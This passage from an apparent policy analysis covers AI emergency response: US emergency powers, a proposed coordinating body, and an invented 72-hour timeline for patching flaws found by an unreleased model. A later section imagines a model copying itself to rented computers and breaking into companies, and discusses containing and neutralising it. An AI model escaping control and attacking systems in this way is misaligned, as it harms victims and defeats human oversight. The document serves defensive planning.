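Existing emergency powers are poorly suited to AI emergencies. CNAS notes that a president who declares a national emergency can use more than 130 otherwise dormant legal powers. But the main economic power covers only threats that come substantially from abroad, and CISA's directives don't bind AI developers. The key powers under the Defense Production Act had expired by November 2025. Officials in a hurry may therefore use whatever power is available, as Commerce did with export controls.

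Lieu makes the same complaint, that there is no option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. Under his bill, the secretary would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. It is unclear, however, when this power would apply. Lieu describes it as covering any model that poses a catastrophic risk, whereas Tom's Hardware describes it as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. On the narrower reading, the secretary could not act against a dangerous model before its release.

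An article in War on the Rocks proposes more safeguards. The government would have to justify its order in writing, keep it short and proportionate, and defend it in court. These conditions would have helped in June, when the public never saw the order or the evidence for it.

The best arrangement is probably a voluntary body with one narrow link to such an official. If a developer refused to delay, the body's director could send the official a written finding about what the model can do and what harm might follow. The official could then order a short delay. The body would not pass on engineers' remarks about who made which mistake. Developers would still choose their words carefully, knowing the link existed, but such a link already exists in practice, as the June withdrawal order showed. With written rules, developers would at least know what to expect.

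### The first 72 hours of an invented emergency

As an example with invented numbers, suppose such a body exists and a developer finds that an unreleased model has uncovered 2,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The software's maintainers can fix a total of 40 flaws a day. Fixing them all would take 50 days, but fixing the worst 100 would take two and a half.

| Hours | Who is told | What they receive | What they decide | What could go wrong |
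|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The developer's security chief and chief executive, then the duty desk | One confirmed flaw by email to CISA, then a call about what the model can do, who can use it and its release date | The developer restricts access to the model; the duty officer activates the plan | Testers don't see the significance, or lawyers delay the call |
| 2–12 | Government testers and one named contact at each rival developer | Testers get access to the model; rivals get a question about their own models | Whether the finding is real, and whether others can repeat it | Testers lack time or equipment; a rival leaks the news |
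| 12–24 | Gold Eagle and the makers of the worst-affected software | Each maker gets only the flaws in its own products | Which 100 flaws come first | The ranking is wrong; an intelligence agency wants to keep a flaw for its own use |
| 24–48 | Information-sharing centres, large infrastructure companies and close allies | Protective steps, with as little detail about the flaws as possible | Operators decide what to disconnect or watch; the developer decides whether to delay release | Someone works out a flaw from the advice; the developer refuses to wait |
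| 48–72 | The responsible cabinet official, then the public | A written assessment; then a short statement and a list of patched products | Whether to seek an order, what to publish and when to meet again | Agencies contradict each other; people panic or ignore the advice |

The developer emails a report of a flaw to the right system before phoning, so that the 2015 law also covers the follow-up conversation about that flaw. The email can be brief because it only has to identify one flaw.

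If the maintainers start work after 24 hours, they will have fixed 80 of the worst 100 flaws by the end of the third day. The remaining 1,920 flaws will take another 48 days. If the developer had planned to release the model three weeks after finding the flaws, the maintainers would have fixed about 800 by then, leaving 1,200 for customers to rediscover. The body therefore has to bring up the release date on the first day, even though the decision can wait.

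Someone first has to find the worst 100 flaws. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each flaw on the list, checking them all takes 1,000 hours, or about two days for 40 engineers working 12-hour shifts. That would use up most of the 72 hours, so the body should start with a rough ranking based on how many machines run each program and whether an attacker needs a password.

A rough ranking will miss some of the worst flaws. If it misses ten of the worst 100, and these are scattered through the other 1,900, they would wait on average about 24 days longer for a patch than the other 90. Engineers should therefore keep checking the list while the first patches are under way.

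The figure of 40 a day is also an average over many maintainers. If 60 of the worst 100 flaws are in one project whose volunteers can fix three a day, those 60 will take 20 days to fix. The body could send the volunteers engineers from larger companies, or have the developer's model draft patches for them to check. Installing the patches takes even longer, as it did with Log4j.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* described a similar scenario in 2024 that ends better. CISA verifies the finding and alerts the National Security Council, agencies use the model to find flaws that need repair, and a hostile country's comparable model does little damage a year later. The example helps show who should talk to whom, but in it nobody refuses to cooperate or leaks information, there are enough engineers, and the defenders have a year to prepare.

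### If the model is outside its developer's control

Now suppose the model has copied itself to rented computers and is breaking into other companies. The duty desk and the secure channel work as before, but several steps change.

A standing body for AI emergencies would put stopping the model ahead of sorting flaws. It would include the cloud company that rents out the computers in the first call, because that company may be able to switch them off faster than the developer can. It would warn possible victims without waiting for a patch or an agreed statement. Because the developer may be liable for the damage, the body would also copy the developer's records and give them to independent investigators, and the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide when testing can restart.

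*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containing a system from neutralising it. Containment cuts off what the system needs to operate, such as computers and network connections. Neutralising it means ensuring it can't restart once those connections return, for example from a dormant copy. The paper recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock markets, for accidental loss of control, and deliberate escalation when a system is actively resisting. The framework is meant for catastrophes, which are far more serious than an incident like Hugging Face, but the two steps still apply. The emergency in the first example winds down as people install patches, whereas this one ends only when someone can show that no copy is still running.

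The victim may also need help that only a developer can give. During the July break-in, Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The administration had made the American companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. A standing body could keep a list of trusted defenders and agree in advance how to give them fuller access within an hour.

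Reporting is also more likely to fail in this case, because the developer has more to lose. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues for stronger reporting requirements, citing the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's. A duty to report would not have helped while OpenAI was unaware of its role, but it would leave a company less room to delay once it knew.

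### Developers alone, or government command

Developers could try to coordinate without the government. They know the models best, and they already share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. In September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three largest developers planned their own body, modelled on the one that brokerage firms fund to police themselves. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House was reviewing a similar body in July, which the government would supervise.

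In the hypothetical emergency, developers alone could handle the first 12 hours well. They could restrict the model, confirm the flaws and ask each other whether other models have the same capability. After that, they would struggle to reach thousands of utilities or learn whether a foreign government was already using one of the flaws. They would also have to agree on the release date themselves, with rivals who gain from a delay. A standards authority might help with that by setting rules in advance, but writing standards is slow and needs different people from emergency response. If the developers' own model had escaped, outsiders would have good reason to distrust an investigation by the developers' own group.

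The main strength of direct government command is that it would work where developers are weakest, because an official could hold back the model in the second hour whatever its developer or rivals wanted. The administration already does something like this, according to ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal safety standards. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

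But an order to withhold the model would not fix any of the 2,000 flaws. It could slow the repairs if it cut off the engineers who were using the model to check patches, as the June order cut off defenders. The government also required the limits that left Hugging Face without American help, presumably to keep attackers from using the models. Officials who give orders without regular contact with defenders will probably make more mistakes like these. Companies that expect an order may also wait until they are certain before they call.

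A standing body would usually be slower than an official's order and might know less about the models than the developers do. But it can bring in the software makers and infrastructure companies that officials and developers tend to leave out when they act alone. The Internet Governance Project doubts that any government clearinghouse can do this in time, and cites the poor record of CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing. A new body could answer that objection by publishing how long it takes to acknowledge a report and pass on a warning, even when the contents have to stay secret.
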